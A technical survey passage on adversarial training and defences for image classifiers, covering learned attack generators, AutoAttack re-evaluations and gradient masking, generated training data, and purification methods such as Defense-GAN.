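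An attacker that always found the worst perturbation immediately would not need this variety. It would switch to B as soon as w fell slightly below 0, and small updates would keep w near 0. A generator switches slowly because all images share its weights and each update changes them only a little. PGD does not lag because it starts afresh on every batch. With random starting points, it also reaches different perturbations of similar strength, as Mądry and colleagues found. Ordinary adversarial training therefore already has some variety, and a diversity term mainly compensates for generators' slow switching.

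The diversity term can also waste training by making the generator output a third perturbation that the classifier already resists and so learns little from.

### A recursive and stochastic generator

In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) criticize earlier generators for producing a perturbation in a single step and always giving the same one for the same input. Their generator is recursive, building the perturbation over several steps, and it also receives random noise, so it can produce different perturbations for the same input. Later papers call the method L2L-DA.

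According to Baytaş and Deb, the generator's inputs are the image, the gradient and the noise, and an extra loss enforces diversity. Adding a random code z to Jiang and colleagues' two-step attacker gives the general form of such a step:

δ_(k+1) = Π( δ_k + G(x + δ_k, ∇ₓL(f(x + δ_k), y), z) )

Here δ_k is the perturbation after k steps, and Π keeps it within the budget. The gradient indicates how the classifier is vulnerable at the current point, so a later step can correct an earlier one. Varying the code z lets the generator follow different sequences of steps from the same image.

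In each round of training, the generator turns a batch of images into attacks, its weights are updated to raise the classifier's loss and the diversity term, and the classifier's weights are updated to lower its loss on the attacked images. The diversity term rewards the generator for producing different perturbations from different latent codes, as in the diversity-sensitive GAN. Its weight is set by "dsgan_lambda" in the source code.

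Jang and colleagues' published code uses ten generator steps and a code of eight numbers. The other main settings depend on the data:

| Data | Classifier | Budget | Diversity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 0.3 |

The small weight for MNIST may partly reflect the larger budget. Two perturbations can differ by up to 0.6 at an MNIST pixel but only 0.063 at a CIFAR-10 pixel value. If the term measures pixel distance, the same weight would reward variety almost ten times as strongly at each MNIST pixel.

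The code can also use the generator to attack the finished classifier. It first trains the generator for up to another 48,000 steps with the classifier fixed. Without this extra training, the attack could be weak simply because the generator had not adapted to the final classifier.

Jang and colleagues report that their classifiers were more robust than earlier ones to a range of white-box and black-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But according to the instructions for their code, they stopped training early based on test performance. Some of the variation in accuracy between checkpoints is luck on the particular test images, so choosing a checkpoint by its test results makes the reported figures somewhat too high. The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint using a separate set of images.

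### The AutoAttack test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table compares their results with those for the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Each figure is the percentage of test images classified correctly:

| | L2L-DA, CIFAR-10 | PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | L2L-DA, MNIST | PGD-trained, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.91 | 87.14 | 98.47 | 98.53 |
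| Robust accuracy originally reported | 37.40 | 47.04 | 94.61 | 89.62 |
| PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 37.76 | 44.75 | 94.05 | 90.57 |
| PGD variant, ratio loss | 34.96 | 44.28 | 93.56 | 90.57 |
| FAB | 35.50 | 44.75 | 94.74 | 93.69 |
| Square Attack | 44.33 | 53.10 | 88.00 | 88.56 |
| All four together | 34.95 | 44.04 | 87.99 | 88.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the original claim mostly held. Under AutoAttack, L2L-DA's accuracy was 2.45 percentage points below the reported figure, a slightly smaller gap than the 3.00 points for the PGD-trained network. Several other defences in the same test fell more than 20 points below their reported figures. The gradient-free Square Attack was by far the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks, so there is no sign of gradient masking.

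The loss of 2.45 points comes from Croce and Hein's stronger attacks, not from early stopping. They tested the released classifier on the same test set, so their figure also benefits from the choice of checkpoint.

L2L-DA was nine points less robust than the PGD-trained network, but this doesn't show which training method is better because the networks differed in size. Jang and colleagues used a ResNet-20, while Mądry and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10, which is much deeper and wider. The larger network also classified more clean images correctly. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy only partly adjusts for this, and the PGD-trained network still scores higher, at 51% compared with 44% for L2L-DA.

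Model size is probably not the whole explanation, since Croce and Hein observe that larger models were not consistently more robust. A 32-layer ResNet they tested, adversarially trained with a different loss, had 80.89% clean accuracy and 43.48% robust accuracy. This suggests that a fairly small network can do considerably better than 34.95%, though the ResNet's training also differed in other ways.

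A proper comparison would train the same ResNet-20 three times: with PGD, with the recursive generator, and with the recursive generator at a diversity weight of zero. Testing all three with AutoAttack could then measure how much robustness the generator adds and how much of that comes from diversity. Croce and Hein tested only the finished classifiers, so their results cannot separate the effect of diverse attacks from the effect of taking ten steps.

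### Square Attack on MNIST

On MNIST, AutoAttack reversed the original ranking. The reported figures put L2L-DA five points ahead of the PGD-trained network, at 94.61% against 89.62%. Under AutoAttack, that lead disappeared, and L2L-DA scored 87.99% against 88.50%. The new gap is only 51 images out of 10,000, and a different random start in training might change it.

Part of that lead came from testing the two networks with attacks of different strength. The PGD-trained network's 89.62% accuracy was measured with the 50-restart PGD attack in the MNIST challenge. AutoAttack lowered that accuracy by only 1.12 points, but it lowered the accuracy reported in Jang and colleagues' paper by 6.62 points.

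Nearly all of the improvement on L2L-DA came from Square Attack, which reduced accuracy to 88.00%. The best of the three gradient-based attacks reduced it to 93.56%. All four attacks had the same budget of 0.3, so the gradient-based attacks were allowed to use the perturbations that Square Attack found, but the gradients did not lead to them. Adding the other three attacks to Square Attack lowered accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points, or one image.

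The black-box attack beat the white-box ones, which Athalye and colleagues described as a warning sign. The classifier appears to mask its gradients to some extent, so testing it with gradient-based attacks alone would miss hundreds of errors. Croce and Hein's version of PGD, run with five random restarts, reduced accuracy to about 92%, which narrowed the gap with the black-box attack but did not close it.

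Other classifiers showed the masking too. Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST classifiers tested, including the PGD-trained one. But L2L-DA had the widest gap between Square Attack and the best gradient-based attack, at 5.56 points, compared with 2.01 points for the PGD-trained network.

The training method may explain the gap. When an attacker relies on gradients, as PGD does, the classifier can lower its loss by masking the gradients instead of removing its errors. A learned attacker may make this easier, since the generator must also learn to interpret misleading gradients. This explanation is incomplete, because the CIFAR-10 classifier had the same kind of training and shows no such gap. The much larger budget on MNIST probably contributes.

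Despite both results, training against the L2L-DA generator did make the classifiers robust. They were about as robust as PGD-trained classifiers on MNIST and less robust on CIFAR-10, where the network was smaller. An undefended classifier would get almost every image wrong under these attacks, and the accuracy of some defences in the same test fell to zero.

### Variety without the image or the gradient

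Baytaş and Deb sought even more varied perturbations. They argue that a generator given an image or its gradient may produce only one subtle perturbation around that image. Their generator receives only 640 random numbers and produces a perturbation in a single pass. Since it never receives the image, each set of numbers gives a universal perturbation, as in NAG.

They also dropped the tanh function that Wang and Yu used to enforce the budget, because in their experience it pushed most values to the two extremes and reduced variety. They instead cut off values beyond the budget, which left more of the range in use.

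The generator is trained to maximise the optimal transport distance between the classifier's features for a batch of clean images and its features for the attacked versions, rather than to cause wrong labels directly. To compute this distance, the program matches the two sets so that the squared differences in features are as small as possible overall. The classifier is trained to minimise the same distance plus its ordinary loss on the attacked images.

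Because the distance compares whole sets, it can miss some attacks. Suppose two clean images have features 0 and 10. If an attack changes them to 1 and 9, the smallest total difference is 2, from pairing 0 with 1 and 10 with 9. If the attack swaps them, so that the first image has 10 and the second has 0, the smallest total is 0, because each value pairs with its equal. An attack that turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat would therefore give the generator little reward, even though it fooled the classifier on every image.

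On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy depended heavily on how thorough the attack was:

| Attack | PGD-trained classifier | Baytaş and Deb's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.25% | 94.17% |
| FGSM | 62.64% | 79.99% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 49.67% | 69.02% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.91% | 57.50% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.29% | 48.62% |
| CW, 100 steps | 46.54% | 27.54% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack, CW, optimizes the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong score. The PGD-trained classifier lost only about four points of accuracy when PGD went from 7 to 100 steps, so longer attacks would probably reduce it little further. The other classifier lost more than 20 points over the same increase, and another 21 under CW. Short attacks therefore make it look far more robust than it is, and its true accuracy under attack is at most 27.54%.

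Baytaş and Deb's classifier did not do especially well against other generators either. When they trained AdvGAN to attack each classifier, theirs kept 72.44% accuracy and the PGD-trained one kept 84.98%.

Baytaş and Deb's results were better on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Under a 100-step CW attack, their classifier had 38.25% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.87% for a PGD-trained classifier. On SVHN, the figures were 46.33% and 41.60%. But feature scattering, an earlier defence that used the same transport distance, did much worse in an independent test than in its own paper. The paper reported 60.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Croce and Hein reduced to 36.64%. Baytaş and Deb's results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN need the same kind of test before they count as evidence that training against varied attacks improves robustness.

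### Strength without a diversity term

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, focus on strengthening the inner attack. To test whether a better search would help, they first replaced PGD's fixed step size on MNIST with a line search, which starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. A classifier trained on ordinary PGD attacks kept 87.33% accuracy under PGD and 86.09% under the stronger line-search attack. A classifier trained on the line-search attack did better against both, with 88.71% and 88.00%.

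A line search at every step is too slow for regular training, so they trained a small recurrent network to choose the steps. For each pixel value, the network receives the gradient g_t and a memory h_t of earlier steps, and computes

δ_t = tanh(V h_t)

h_(t+1) = tanh(U g_t + W h_t)

The program adds δ_t to the pixel value and projects the result back into the budget. Each pixel value has its own memory, but all share the weights U, V and W, which keeps the network tiny. With a memory of ten numbers, U and V have ten weights each and W has 100, which gives the 120 parameters that Xiong and Hsieh report.

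They left out the constant terms that such a network normally has. A constant in the first equation would make the network keep moving a pixel even after the gradient and the memory had reached zero, pushing the attack away from a maximum it had already found. They also trained the network on the loss after every step, giving later steps more weight, because training on only the final loss made the search converge more slowly.

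Jang and colleagues' generator has almost 5,000 times as many parameters as the recurrent network. In Xiong and Hsieh's comparison, it took 1,972 seconds per training epoch, versus 269 for the recurrent network. Replacing PGD with a generator was meant to save computation, but that saving is lost when the generator is a large network that needs ten passes, each with its own gradient computation.

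Xiong and Hsieh also report better robustness than both PGD training and the earlier convolutional attackers, including L2L-DA. Their method has no diversity term. If the result holds up, a learned attacker can be useful without diversity, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to conclude that diversity doesn't help. Xiong and Hsieh attribute the earlier attackers' weaker results to the size of their convolutional generators, which makes it even harder to train two competing networks together.

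### Defending against several kinds of attack

Attack variety may matter more when the attacker is not held to one kind of limit on perturbation size. All the methods above cap or penalize the size of the perturbations they train against, usually by capping the change to each pixel. A classifier that resists small changes everywhere may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels. Training on every kind of attack at once is possible but takes a lot of computation.

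*Adversarial Distributional Training*, which learns a distribution of perturbations for each image, gives some support to this view. Baytaş and Deb judge its accuracy to be below the best results on standard benchmarks but more consistent across attacks. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) goes further, claiming that training on varied generated changes protects a classifier against unforeseen attacks and improves its accuracy on clean images. *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (ATGAN, 2021) also combines a GAN with adversarial training.

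While L2L-DA rewards its generator when the classifier fails, *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) trains a Meta Noise Generator to produce noise that makes the classifier more robust to several types of attack. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one model learns from its effect on another model's training.

This goal removes the need to choose a measure of difference between perturbations, because a new perturbation is worth generating if training on it makes the classifier more robust. The hard part is instead choosing the attacks used to measure robustness during training, because nothing trains the generator to prepare the classifier for a kind of attack that this measure leaves out.

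## Do generated images help as adversarial training data?

A generator can supply whole images for adversarial training, as well as perturbations. In some methods, the generated images are themselves the attacks. The generator produces images meant to be hard to classify, and the classifier trains on them unmodified. In other methods, the generator produces ordinary images, and PGD perturbs them during training just as it does real ones. Good evidence supports only the second approach.

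### Images near the decision boundary

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, start from the idea that adversarial examples lie in many directions around an image and any one attack finds only some of them. A classifier trained on FGSM or PGD examples may therefore remain vulnerable in the other directions. But every adversarial example lies across the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's prediction changes, so Sun and colleagues train on labelled images close to that surface, hoping to cover all the directions.

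Their generator comes from an auxiliary classifier GAN, the type that Song and colleagues searched for attacks. Its loss has one extra term:

L = L_G + β · E[ KL( U ‖ f(G(z, y)) ) ]

L_G is the usual loss, which keeps the image realistic and recognisable as class y. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares it with the classifier's output p:

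KL(U ‖ p) = Σ (1/K) · log( (1/K) / p_k )

With two classes, the divergence is 0 for an output of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.51 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 for 0.99 and 0.01. Lowering this term pushes the generator towards images for which the classifier f gives every class a similar probability. f stays fixed while the GAN trains, then trains further on a mix of clean and generated images. Each generated image is labelled with the class requested from the generator.

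With ten classes, the term mainly rewards images that the classifier finds about equally likely to belong to any class, although an adversarial example usually has to cross only the border between two. If the classifier gives one class a probability of 0.991 and the other nine 0.001 each, the divergence is 3.92. It falls only to 3.36 for an image exactly halfway between two classes, with 0.496 for each and 0.001 for the other eight.

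The reported results are remarkable. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Defensive distillation, one of the comparison methods, trains a classifier on the softened outputs of an earlier classifier.

| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | Defensive distillation | Boundary Conditional GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.2% | 84.9% | 80.9% |
| FGSM, budget 0.03 | 23.0% | 54.3% | 75.5% | 80.2% |
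| PGD, 8 steps | 1.6% | 38.9% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| CW | 0.1% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 80.7% |

No attack lowers the new classifier's accuracy by even one percentage point, which is suspicious. This version of CW has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so an accuracy of 80.7% under attack means the search failed, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Distillation kept 75.1% accuracy under PGD and none under CW, so high accuracy under this PGD attack doesn't show that a classifier is robust. Sun and colleagues also report that the smallest perturbation that changes the answer has an average size of 2.00 for their method, 1.84 for distillation and 0.41 for PGD training. This measure probably reflects masking too, because it puts distillation far above PGD training even though CW defeats distillation on every image. The paper includes no gradient-free attack and no attack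 adapted to the defence, and without results from such attacks the 80% figures are not evidence of robustness.

### Moving features across the boundary

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, look for the boundary among the classifier's own internal features. Their method, LAD, works in five steps:

1. Pass images through the classifier and record a feature vector z from near the end of the network. For LeNet on MNIST, z has 500 numbers.
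2. Train a decoder G to rebuild each image from its features.
3. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to separate the features of two classes. An SVM finds the flat boundary with the widest margin on either side, and the direction straight across it is its normal, d. An attention layer also gives each feature a weight, β.
4. Move the features across the boundary and decode them: x′ = G(z + ε · β · d).
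5. Train the classifier on the original images and the decoded ones, giving both the original labels.

Here ε is a distance in feature space, unrelated to the pixel budget. In an invented example with two features, both with weight 1, d is (0.6, 0.8) and the boundary is the line 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ = 5. An image with features (1, 0.5) has a score of 1. A step of ε = 4 along d moves its features to (3.4, 3.7), which is on the boundary, and any longer step crosses it.

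As ε grows, the decoded picture gradually comes to look like the other class. In one series a 0 becomes a 5, and Zhou and colleagues describe the images at ε = 9 and ε = 11 as ambiguous even to people. Training uses the label 0 for every image in the series. Accuracy on clean digits fell as ε increased, as one would expect if more labels became doubtful.

LAD's gains were small against strong attacks. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, accuracy rose from 1.77% to 21.67% under FGSM, but only from 0.6% to 9.44% under PGD. Both attacks used the gradients of the original LeNet, so the retrained network was never tested on perturbations computed against it. With a very small ε, accuracy on clean digits rose from 99.13% to 99.34%, which is 21 more images classified correctly. However, the adversarial images used for retraining were altered copies of test images, so this gain is not reliable.

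*LADDER* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2022), by the same three researchers, develops the idea further and aims for a better balance between accuracy on clean images and robustness. Most of its tests use attacks made without access to the defended network. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoAttack, the LADDER classifier had 47.75% accuracy, only about five percentage points more than an undefended network (42.31%) and well below a PGD-trained one (69.37%). This was a mild test, since AutoAttack aimed directly at an undefended network would reduce its accuracy to almost zero.

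The result was clearer under direct attacks on MNIST, where PGD left the LADDER network with 9.02% accuracy, compared with 76.28% for a network trained on FGSM examples. LADDER still had the best average rank in that comparison because the ranking weights all five attacks equally, and three of them were so weak that even the undefended network kept over 90% accuracy.

The choice of direction may not matter much either. A variant that moved the features in a random direction, rather than one based on the SVM's boundary, tied with LADDER on average rank in the main MNIST tests and came close to it under direct PGD, with 8.52%. On SVHN, however, the boundary direction had a clear advantage.

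Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that generator-based defences have difficulty with data such as CIFAR-10. They also propose adding LADDER to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The combination beat TRADES alone in 23 of 28 comparisons, again mostly under attacks built on other networks. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy from 74.32% to 80.70% and accuracy on AutoAttack's images from 73.79% to 76.78%. These results are more promising than those for LADDER alone, but they might not hold under a direct attack.

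LADDER's strongest results are against its own attack. On MNIST, each kind of training helped mainly against the kind of attack it used:

| Attack | Undefended | Trained on FGSM | Trained with LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.69% | 76.28% | 9.02% |
| LADDER's images | 69.78% | 66.81% | 98.23% |

The 98.23% score may be too high. If some of LADDER's images show the other digit, a network trained on similar images could score well by repeating the wrong label. But the pattern in the rest of the table has a good explanation.

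### On and off the data manifold

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Realistic images occupy a small, connected part of the space of possible images, which researchers call the data manifold. A perfect image generator would produce every image on the manifold and nothing else. Making a digit slightly bolder moves the image along the manifold, while scattering faint grey specks over its black background moves it off the manifold.

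Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether these two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses. They needed data with a known manifold, so they built a dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The latent variables are the letter, the typeface and the transformation settings. For real data, including the handwritten characters of EMNIST, they trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class.

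They ran PGD with a budget of 0.3, then searched for the closest image on the manifold to each adversarial example. If the manifold were a horizontal line with the original image at (0, 0), an attack that moved the image to (3, 0) would leave it on the manifold. An attack that moved it to (0, 3) would put it 3 away from the manifold, and the nearest point on the line would be the original image. On FONTS, the nearest image on the manifold was almost always the original, so PGD's perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The result was similar on EMNIST, where the estimate of the manifold was rougher.

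To attack along the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed the latent code z of an image instead:

max over ‖ζ‖ ≤ η of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y )

Here dec is the decoder, and η was 0.3. This method searches the latent space while staying close to a given image. Because each decoder was trained on only one class, the changed image should keep its label, although an imperfect decoder can't guarantee this. Such attacks existed on every data set but were much harder to find than PGD attacks. Some removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

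In the main experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. With more data, networks made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images, and attacks along the manifold succeeded less often. The relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new images correctly. In principle, however, a network could have one without the other. Test error is an average over images, whereas an attack looks for the worst image near each one, so a network with 1% test error could still misclassify some image close to every test image.

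As the training set grew, PGD's success rate hardly changed against normally trained networks but fell against adversarially trained ones. More images therefore helped against perturbations off the manifold only when training included such perturbations. Adversarial training also needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to reach the same clean accuracy, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the network also having to learn patterns that look like noise.

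Training on attacks along the manifold improved clean accuracy, especially when there were few training images. The benefit shrank as the decoder got worse and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. It returned when Stutz and colleagues replaced the decoder with shifts, rotations and similar changes chosen to fool the classifier. Training on both kinds of attack gave an intermediate result, with better clean accuracy than PGD training alone but less robustness to PGD.

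The experiments used small networks and fairly simple images, but their findings fit LADDER's results well. LADDER trains on decoded images, so the classifier mostly learns about changes a decoder can produce, which differ from the changes PGD makes. The Boundary Conditional GAN's reported near-complete protection against pixel perturbations is harder to believe for the same reason, since its training images also come straight from a generator. The small-network experiments suggest using a generator to supply more starting images for PGD instead.

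### Running PGD on generated images

Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, took this approach after noticing that the robustness gained from adversarial training carries over poorly to new images. They trained a VGG-16 network with PGD on CIFAR-10 and tracked the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image. The gradient settled at a low value on training images but kept growing on test images. The network had become insensitive to small changes in the images it was trained on, but not in other images.

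A GAN can provide pictures from the gaps between the training images. The classifier, with weights w, then minimises

L_real(w) + λ · L_fake(w)

where each part is the ordinary adversarial training loss. L_real uses the original images, L_fake uses generated ones, and λ sets the balance between them.

Rob-GAN trains the generator and the classifier together. The classifier is also the discriminator, so it learns both to name an image's class and to tell whether the image is real or generated. During this stage, PGD attacks only the real images. A final round of training drops the real-or-generated task and uses PGD on both real and generated images.

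Liu and Hsieh compared this with plain adversarial training of the same network. They scaled pixel values to the range −1 to 1, so their perturbation budgets of 0.04 and 0.08 correspond to about 5/255 and 10/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.74% to 57.43% at the smaller budget and from 23.58% to 30.25% at the larger one. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 81.45% to 81.1%.

The gains were larger on a 143-class part of ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose from 20.05% to 32.4%. But the baseline misclassified four in five clean images, so it was easy to improve on. Rob-GAN also adds both extra images and the task of spotting generated ones, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two produced the gains. Liu and Hsieh tested only PGD and expected other gradient-based attacks to give the same results. Athalye and colleagues' work gives reason to check that, though a gain of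 four to seven points is plausible.

Liu and Hsieh report that training the discriminator on attacked images also made the GAN converge three to seven times faster. If tiny changes can fool the discriminator, the generator can fool it without improving its images much.

### From thousands of images to millions

By 2021, extra training data was well known to improve robustness. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, cite a network that reached 57.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the original 50,000 training images and 65.87% with additional photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. The owners of that collection later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal and colleagues asked whether images from a generator trained only on the original 50,000 could replace those photographs.

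Their procedure has three stages:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original images.
2. Generate a large set of new images and let the ordinary classifier label them.
3. Train a robust classifier with PGD on a mixture of original and generated images.

The loss in the last stage is

α · E_real[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ] + (1 − α) · E_gen[ max L(f(x + δ), f_NR(x)) ]

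where f_NR is the ordinary classifier, each maximum runs over perturbations δ within the budget, and α is the weight on original images. If α is 1, this is standard adversarial training.

Before using a good generator, Gowal and colleagues tried a deliberately crude one. For each class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian, which models the average value of every pixel and how the values vary together, to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples from it. The samples were extremely blurry, but training on 80% real and 20% blurry images still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points. Any share of real images between 50% and 90% gave some improvement.

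Gowal and colleagues suggest that the new images must be varied and must differ from the existing ones. Common augmentation methods, such as cutting out part of a picture or blending two pictures, had not improved adversarial training more than simple flips and crops do. These methods produce variants close to the originals, and adversarial training already covers the neighbourhood of each original.

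The best images came from DDPM, an early diffusion model. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, under AutoAttack or a slightly extended version of it:

| Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images only, best earlier result | 57.14% |
| Original images and real photographs, same network | 65.87% |
| Original images and DDPM images, best result of Gowal and colleagues | 66.10% |

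The paper's headline result is the 8.96-point difference between the first and last rows, but the networks and training may have differed in other ways. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a more direct estimate from experiments with a single architecture, WRN-28-10. Adding DDPM images raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points over training on the original images alone. In the same experiments, training on a million generated images alone also worked better than training on the 50,000 real images.

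On CIFAR-100, Gowal and colleagues improved the best earlier result without external data by 3.29 points, to 33.49%. On CIFAR-10, the gain against perturbations with an ℓ2 size of at most 128/255 was 3.81 points, to 78.31%. None of these gains depended on a learned attacker or a diversity term, since they created the attacks with PGD and used the generator only for images.

Better generators and more images have since raised robust accuracy further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model and 50 million generated images to reach 70.69% on CIFAR-10. This was then the best result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported about 74%, also with synthetic images, and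 projected that accuracy would level off at around 90% with further scaling.

### Wrong labels and missing images

Nobody checks millions of generated images by hand, so some of their labels will be wrong. If the ordinary classifier mislabels 5% of a million images, there are 50,000 wrong labels, as many as there are images in the original training set. Adversarial training makes each wrong label more harmful, because the robust classifier also learns the wrong answer for every perturbed version of the image.

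Labelling images after they are generated avoids one source of error. If a generator conditioned on the label "cat" produces a dog, the Boundary Conditional GAN keeps the label "cat", while Gowal and colleagues' classifier can still label the image a dog. Labelling after generation works best on clear, typical images. Any labelling is least reliable on images near the decision boundary, which some methods deliberately generate.

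A non-robust classifier can label the generated images, even though tiny perturbations can fool it, because it labels them before PGD attacks them. The remaining risk is that the generator produces an adversarial example by accident. Gowal and colleagues' theory requires the probability of this to be zero.

A generator may also cover the data poorly. It may never produce certain kinds of dog, however many images it makes, and researchers had found that classifiers trained on generated images were less accurate than those trained on real ones. Gowal and colleagues accept that generative models tend to lack variety. They compared four and found that DDPM's images were closest to the test set in the Inception network's feature space. This agrees with the training results in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, where images from every model helped a little in the right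 mixture, but only DDPM's helped substantially. Mixing in the original images also protects against gaps in the generated ones.

Their theory gives two sets of conditions under which generated data would be as good as real data. Both require the ordinary classifier to label every realistic image correctly. For a classifier of limited size, the generated images must also follow the same distribution as real ones. The blurry Gaussian samples clearly don't, yet they helped. For a classifier of unlimited size, the generator only needs some chance of producing every realistic image and no chance of producing accidental adversarial examples. Such a classifier can fit the unrealistic images without getting worse on realistic ones, whereas a limited classifier has to divide its capacity between them. This would explain why the blurry images did harm once they made up more than half of the mixture.

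No real generator or classifier meets these idealised conditions exactly. They show that generated images can be useful without being perfect, but we can't use them to predict how much a particular set of images will help.

Generated images can help even though a generator trained on 50,000 images has no information beyond what those images contain. Adversarial training makes poor use of the original images, as Liu and Hsieh's gradient measurements show. A generator produces plausible images between and around them, and PGD can then attack the classifier there as well. New photographs should still help more, because they include objects and views that are missing from the generator's training data. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, classifiers trained with generated images were less robust than those trained with 500,000 extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny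 Images.

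## Can a generative model remove an attack from an input?

Stutz and colleagues found that PGD pushes an image almost straight off the data manifold, and that the realistic image nearest to the attacked one is usually the original. This suggests another use for a generative model, called purification. Before classifying an input, the defender replaces it with a similar image from the model, hoping to remove the perturbation. Purification works with an existing classifier and needs no examples of the attack, whereas adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack it uses.

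### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images only. To classify an input x, their defence first looks for the latent code whose image is closest to it:

z* = arg min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of x. If the generator can produce only realistic digits, G(z*) should show the same digit without the perturbation.

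The search starts from a random code and takes L steps of gradient descent. It can get stuck at a poor match, so the program runs it from R random starting codes and keeps the closest image. The main experiments use 200 steps and 10 starts, which takes about 0.7 seconds per digit. With 100 steps, increasing the number of starts from 1 to 20 raised accuracy on clean MNIST digits from 70.4% to 99.7%.

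Increasing the search from 400 to 1,600 steps raised clean accuracy from 98.7% to 99.6% but lowered accuracy under an FGSM attack from 93.3% to 90.8%. With enough steps, the generator starts to reproduce parts of the perturbation, so the defence depends on stopping the search early.

The table shows accuracy on MNIST for one of the classifiers tested. FGSM had a budget of 0.3, and CW had no fixed budget. In the black-box test, the attacker computed FGSM on a substitute network.

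| Attack | No defence | MagNet | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 21.7% | 19.1% | 98.8% |
| CW, white-box | 14.1% | 3.8% | 98.9% |
| FGSM, black-box | 63.4% | 69.4% | 93.1% |

Samangouei and colleagues expected white-box attacks to fail because the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole search. Each step computes

z_(k+1) = z_k − η · ∇_z ‖G(z_k) − x‖²

so z* depends on x through a chain of 200 such steps, and the cost of the calculation grows with every step. They also found that accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200, and concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust.

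Their own results suggest a different explanation, gradient masking. One sign is that the black-box FGSM attack did more damage than the white-box one, on this classifier and on the three others in both tests. Athalye and colleagues noticed another sign, which is that CW fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30% of images even though there was no limit on how much it could change the image.

### MagNet and PixelDefend

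MagNet (2017) replaces the search with an autoencoder, which moves the input towards the manifold in a single pass. It can also choose at random among several autoencoders. MagNet was designed for an attacker who knows everything about the system except its parameters. In Samangouei and colleagues' white-box tests on MNIST, where the attacker also knew the parameters, its accuracy was between 2.1% and 19.1%. An attacker can backpropagate through an autoencoder as easily as through the classifier, and so can attack the two together as one deeper network.

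PixelDefend uses an autoregressive model, which assigns a probability to an image by predicting its pixels one at a time. The defence goes through the image and changes pixels within a small budget to make the whole image more probable. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. They dismissed attacks on the complete system because differentiating through so many steps would take a lot of computation and the gradients would vanish.

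### Approximating the backward pass

An attacker does not need the purifier's exact gradient. Athalye and colleagues' remedy for filters with no usable derivative, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation or BPDA, works here too. Let g be the purifier and f the classifier. A good purifier barely changes a clean image, so the identity can stand in for g on the backward pass:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

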